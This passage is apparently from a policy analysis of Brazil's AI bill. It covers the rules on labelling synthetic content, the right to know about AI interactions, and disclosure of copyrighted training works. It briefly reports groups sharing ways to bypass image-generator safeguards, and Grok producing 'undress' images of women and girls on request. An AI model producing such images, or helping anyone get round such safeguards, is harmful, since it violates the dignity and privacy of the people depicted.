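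By June 2026 Ribeiro had still not finished his report. On 9 June the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, saying the text was still being drafted and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026; Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). An agreement would matter because any changes the Chamber makes have to go back to the Senate.

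The known decisions since then do not concern the rules on general-purpose AI. In mid-June Ribeiro ruled out using the bill to create incentives for data centres and asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on them (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). He was still rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

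The limit to systemic risk has the Senate's approval but not yet the Chamber's, and Ribeiro can still propose changing it.

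## Labelling synthetic content and disclosing training material

The transparency rules were weakened less during 2024 than the duties that apply before release. Both the June text and the approved text require AI systems to mark synthetic content, give people the right to know when they are dealing with AI, and require developers to disclose the protected works they used in training. However, the duty to mark content may not apply to the systems that produce most deepfakes, and the Senate did not resolve this.

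| Rule | 18 June text | Approved text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier in synthetic content | Article 19 | Article 19, still among the high-risk rules | Kept |
| Joint work on detection and labelling | Article 24 | Article 20 | Kept and moved |
| Right to know about interactions with AI | Information must come beforehand | No longer has to come beforehand | Weakened |
| Disclosure of protected works used in training | Article 60 | Article 62 | Kept |
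| Payment to rights holders | Regulators work out the terms in an experimental scheme | AI companies must pay for commercial use | Strengthened |

### What article 19 requires

Article 19 of the June text requires systems that generate synthetic content to include an identifier in that content. The identifier must let others verify the content's authenticity, or details of its origin, modification or transmission. The rule comes from Senator Vanderlan Cardoso's amendment 4, which Gomes (2024) accepted in full in *Parecer*.

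Synthetic content means information, such as images, video, audio and text, that an AI system has generated or significantly modified. A photograph in which an app swaps someone's face would count, but one with slightly brighter colours probably would not.

Developers can mark content in several ways:

- **Watermark:** a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels or to a model's choice of words. People rarely notice it, but software can detect it.
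- **Metadata:** information attached to a file, for example about which program made it and when someone edited it.
- **Visible notice:** a caption such as "made with AI" that anyone can read.

Article 19 requires a means of verification, which a watermark or metadata can provide, but it does not require a visible notice. A voter who receives a fake video of a candidate might therefore notice nothing unusual, even if the file carries a valid identifier. A Culture Ministry presentation of September 2025, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, describes the approved rules as labelling and identification by metadata.

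Two of the bills before the committee went further on advertising. Senator Rodrigo Cunha's bill on images of dead people and Senator Chico Rodrigues's consumer bill both required a conspicuous notice on advertisements that used AI to create or manipulate a person's image or voice. Article 19 does not require this notice, but it makes clear that an identifier does not replace other transparency requirements.

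The duty takes account of the state of the art, which the bill defines as reasonable and available technical means, based on evidence and established good practice. The standard can therefore rise as tools improve, but a developer can also argue that no reliable method exists yet for its kind of content, such as short texts. The article sets no minimum for how much editing an identifier must survive. The June version makes no exception for films, satire or other artistic works.

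Regulations would add further parameters. Article 19 does not name the regulator that would write them, but the ANPD is the most likely one, in collaboration with the other regulators, because article 45 of the June text lets it issue binding rules on the information that companies publish about their use of AI.

Because article 19 is outside the section on general-purpose and generative AI, the June timetable gives companies two years to prepare for it.

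### Which systems must add an identifier

Article 19 is worded to cover any AI system that generates synthetic content, but it sits in the section on high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether it applies to other systems.

There are good reasons to read the article broadly. In a passage on generative AI in his June report, Gomes wrote that *all* synthetic content would have to include identifying marks. Under a narrow reading, the article would also rarely apply, because the high-risk list consists mostly of uses such as recruitment, medical diagnosis and border control, which seldom involve making pictures or videos.

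The text of the articles, as well as the section heading, supports a narrow reading. Article 19 places the duty on "the system" and names no person or company. The next article in the June text requires developers of high-risk systems to make sure their systems comply with the whole governance chapter. Developers of other systems have no matching duty, so a company that makes an ordinary image generator could argue that article 19 does not bind it.

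The approved text does not settle the question. A working group that the federal government set up in May 2025 takes the narrow view in the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*. It notes that the bill does not treat general-purpose systems with generative capabilities as high-risk, and concludes that the duty would not cover the main deepfake generators. The Câmara dos Deputados' summary of the bill seems to take the broader view, since it lists identifying synthetic content alongside the duties on generative AI.

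If the narrow reading is right, Gomes widened the gap in December when he removed the item on internet platforms from the high-risk list. That item covered the automated production of content as well as its recommendation, and no other item dealt directly with producing content.

Regulators could add deepfake generators to the high-risk list, but that would also trigger all the other high-risk duties. It would be simpler for the Chamber to move article 19 to the general provisions on governance and name the developer as responsible.

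### Detection, platforms and elections

An identifier is useful only if other people have tools to read it. Article 24 of the June text requires public authorities to work with companies, civil society and researchers to improve the ability to detect and label synthetic content and trace where digital content comes from. It sets no deadline or budget and puts no one in charge, so its effect would depend on later regulations.

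In December, Gomes moved this article next to article 19 and renumbered it article 20 because the two deal with the same subject. He listed the move among his formal changes.

Senator Marcos Rogério's amendment 157 brought a more important change for labelling. Under it, only a specific law could regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. Gomes rejected the amendment on 3 December but accepted it two days later, adding article 77 to prevent interpretations that restrict free speech, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

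The bill could therefore require an image generator to add an identifier, but regulators would probably struggle to use the bill to make a social network preserve that identifier or show it to users. This is a serious limit because most people see synthetic content on social networks and messaging services.

The electoral court's 2024 rules work differently. They apply to campaigns and platforms, and they require a notice that voters can see:

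| | Electoral court, 2024 | Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what must comply | Campaigns and online platforms | The AI system |
| Labelling | Explicit notice on electoral advertising made with AI | Identifier for verification |
| Deepfakes | Banned in campaigns | Allowed, with an identifier |
| Platforms | Liable if they do not remove unlawful content immediately | No duty |

The court also restricted the use of bots and avatars that simulate a conversation between a candidate and a voter.

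These rules are stricter but have not been easy to enforce. The Secretaria de Políticas Digitais cites research on the 2024 municipal elections which found that fake nude images of candidates were very difficult to fight through electoral lawsuits. Possible reasons include slow investigations, the obstacles victims face in bringing a case, and the damage a complaint can do to their campaigns and private lives.

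### Detailed rules and criminal penalties

Gomes accepted the general duty in amendment 4 but rejected Senator Fabiano Contarato's amendment 54, which would have added detailed rules on the use of synthetic content. He gave no reason for the rejection. More detail might have settled who had to add an identifier, but it could also have tied the law to methods that soon went out of date.

Gomes rejected two penal-code amendments, number 6 by Vanderlan Cardoso and number 20 by Senator Alessandro Vieira. Amendment 6, on crimes against honour, covered only audiovisual content that significantly altered reality. Amendment 20, on inauthentic content, set higher penalties for sexual content involving children and for publication online. Gomes said that the bill dealt with civil law, but he gave this reason only for amendment 6.

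Congress has since addressed one of these harms separately through Law 15,123, in force since April 2025, which increases the penalty for psychological violence against women by half when the offender uses AI. This supports Gomes's decision to keep criminal law out of a bill that was already hard to agree on. But the law punishes offenders after the harm is done, and the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais points out that Brazilian legislation still does not require developers of generative AI to take preventive measures to protect women and girls.

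### The right to know about an AI system

Article 5 gives people a right to information about their interactions with AI systems, including that an interaction is automated. This right applies at every level of risk, so a shop's customer-service chatbot would have to make clear that it is not a person. The only exception is for systems used solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence. The information must be free, accessible and easy to understand, and must include standard icons or symbols.

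The June text gives people a right to *prior* information. Gomes had dropped the word "prior" by 3 December, and the approved text also omits it and leaves the details to regulations. A company could now argue that it may tell customers about a chatbot during or after the conversation, when they may already have shared personal information or acted on the chatbot's advice.

People have a right to know when they are interacting with AI, such as a chatbot, but this right does not clearly cover AI-generated content, such as a video watched on a friend's phone. The working group proposes extending the right to AI systems "and their products". This would fill much of the gap that article 19 leaves, because people would have a right to know that a picture or recording is synthetic, whatever the system's level of risk.

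Article 66 of the approved text requires AI systems to respect personality rights, such as the right to one's own image, when they use pictures, audio or video of identifiable people. As with article 19, the weakness is that a broad rule sits in a narrow section, in this case the one on copyright. One of the group's proposals would move it to article 5 and add protection for freedom of expression, so that it covers everyone but still allows satire and parody.

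### What identifiers could achieve

Identifiers work best when nobody is trying to remove them. Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture, for example, does not keep the original file's metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the content, but heavy editing can damage it. A user who runs an open model on their own computer may also be able to switch off the step that adds the watermark.

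The Secretaria de Políticas Digitais describes groups on Reddit and Telegram that share ways to bypass the restrictions on image generators to make pornographic content, often of people who have not consented. These methods target those restrictions rather than identifiers, but people willing to go to this trouble are unlikely to leave an identifier in place.

Synthetic content can cause harm even when it deceives no one. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "undress" women and girls in public photographs. Everyone involved could see that the images came from AI, so an identifier would have done little for the victims. It might help investigators trace an image, but only if it recorded enough about the image's origin.

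The problem is growing fast. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation, received 67,000 reports of AI-generated sexual material involving children in the first half of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The bill's ban on systems intended to produce such material matters far more in these cases than a labelling rule.

Article 19 would be more useful against fraud and everyday confusion. In June 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ruled on a deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo that directed people to an online gambling game. If the video had kept its identifier, the platform could have checked it automatically before accepting or spreading it. The working group thinks identification and traceability could be essential against such scams.

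An identifier can show that content is synthetic, but content without one may also be synthetic. If people come to expect a mark on every fake, they may find an unmarked fake more convincing.

### Disclosing protected works

Article 60 of the June text requires developers to disclose which protected works they used to train their systems. This requirement applies at every level of risk, unlike the summary of training data that the December text requires for systems with systemic risk. Regulations would set the form of the disclosure, including whether a developer has to list individual works or only the collections and websites they came from. The difference could be large for a model trained on billions of web pages.

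An earlier version of the article also applied to deployers. Chico Rodrigues proposed removing them in amendment 44, and Gomes accepted. If a bank uses a chatbot that another company trained on newspaper articles, only the other company must disclose the articles. This is reasonable, because the bank would rarely know what was in the training data.

Other rights depend on this disclosure. The June text lets rights holders forbid the use of their works in AI development, except for non-commercial text and data mining by bodies such as research institutions, libraries, museums and news organisations. These bodies must have lawful access to the works and not unjustifiably harm the rights holders' economic interests. A novelist who does not know that a company has used her books can hardly enforce a ban or ask for payment.

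Creators' groups had pressed for such rules from early on. In an April 2024 letter to senators, the record producers' association Pro-Música Brasil, the federal council of the bar association and other bodies asked for protection for creators and full transparency in how companies develop generative AI (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024). Later, artists led by the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco and Senator Randolfe Rodrigues to defend copyright, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

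Opponents made a last attempt to change the copyright rules before the committee's vote. Marcos Rogério's amendment 151 would have removed copyright from the bill, on the grounds that the subject was complex and needed its own detailed analysis. Of the twelve copyright amendments filed after 28 November, Gomes accepted one in full and seven in part, and rejected four. He recorded amendment 151 as accepted in part, although the copyright rules stayed in the bill.

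He explained all the changes together, saying they balanced the interests of the affected sectors and avoided undue restrictions on copyright. He did not mention any change to the disclosure duty, which became article 62 of the approved text.

According to the law firm BMA, the approved text also requires payment when AI systems use protected works for commercial purposes, even if the owners never gave permission. Rosa (2024), the president of Pro-Música Brasil, argued that the main AI companies are well-funded global giants and that creators have only regulation to protect them. But payment would raise the cost of developing AI in Brazil, and it is hard to calculate what each owner should receive when a model is trained on millions of works.
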